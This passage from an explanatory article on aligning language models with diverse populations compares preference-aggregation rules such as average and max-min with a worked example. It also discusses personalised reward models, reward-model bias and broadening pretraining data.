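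where $u_1$ to $u_n$ are the values that the $n$ people place on the answer, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the worst-off receive. (At $\alpha=1$ the formula becomes the geometric mean.) With $\alpha$ at 0 it gives the plain average. As $\alpha$ grows, the result approaches the value to whoever likes the answer least, a rule known as max-min.

Suppose 60% of raters value advice to go at 1 and advice to stay at 0.6, while the other 40% value advice to go at 0.5 and advice to stay at 1.

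| Rule | Advice to go | Advice to stay | Preferred advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (α = 0) | 0.80 | 0.76 | Go |
| α = 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | Tie |
| Max-min (α → ∞) | 0.50 | 0.60 | Stay |

The raters' values are the same in every row. The choice between the two kinds of advice depends on how much inequality the developer will accept, and ordinary RLHF does not require anyone to decide that.

Sorensen and colleagues point to two existing systems built to find agreement across groups. DeepMind trained a model to write consensus statements, which people preferred to any single statement written by a person. Twitter's Community Notes relied on agreement between users who often disagree. A system can therefore reward broad acceptance, though some questions have no answer that both sides accept.

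The approach needs a lot of data to estimate each person's preferences. Grouping people by nationality reduces the data needed but hides disagreement within a country. One person's 0.6 may also not mean the same as another's. Max-min doesn't account for how many people hold a view, so a very small group could decide the outcome.

Max-min can protect a minority without preserving its view alongside the majority's. In the example, max-min only changes which advice the model favours, and a strongly optimised model would then tell nearly everyone to stay. Preserving both views requires an objective that keeps the spread of answers. Xiao and colleagues' preference matching does this, but it reproduces any bias in the reward model. More comparisons can reduce a reward model's inherited bias, though Christian and colleagues found no amount that reliably removes it. In experiments by Liu, Xu and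 colleagues, a second round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced answers undid a political lean, at least on questions the training covered.

Personalised reward models learn the preferences of each user or group instead of applying one set of preferences to everybody. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* describes methods that do this from little context. They serve the target of adapting to the user but face its main difficulty in a new form, because a model that learns what a user likes may only confirm those preferences.

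### Changing the pretraining data

If part of the bias comes from pretraining, developers could change the pretraining text. Sorensen and colleagues suggest training on more data from the population a model should represent, which they consider promising but did not test. Pretraining rewards a model for reproducing how often people write different things, so adding text from a population should make the model's output more like what that population writes.

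Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 on Chinese state media and found that extra text can change a model's answers. But their experiment also shows why more text in a language may not represent its speakers, since what is online depends on who can publish and what the authorities allow.

The content of training data may matter more than its language. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite a preference-training experiment by Jinnai, in which a model trained on English data that reflected Japanese moral norms did better than one trained on Japanese data that reflected Western norms. If the same is true of pretraining, translating American web pages into Arabic would make a model more fluent in Arabic without bringing it closer to Arab users' values.

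Post-training could remove much of the variety that a developer adds by broadening the pretraining text. In the comparisons by Sorensen and colleagues, tuned models were further from Japanese, American and German opinion than their base versions were. The developer would therefore need to test the model again after supervised fine-tuning and preference training.
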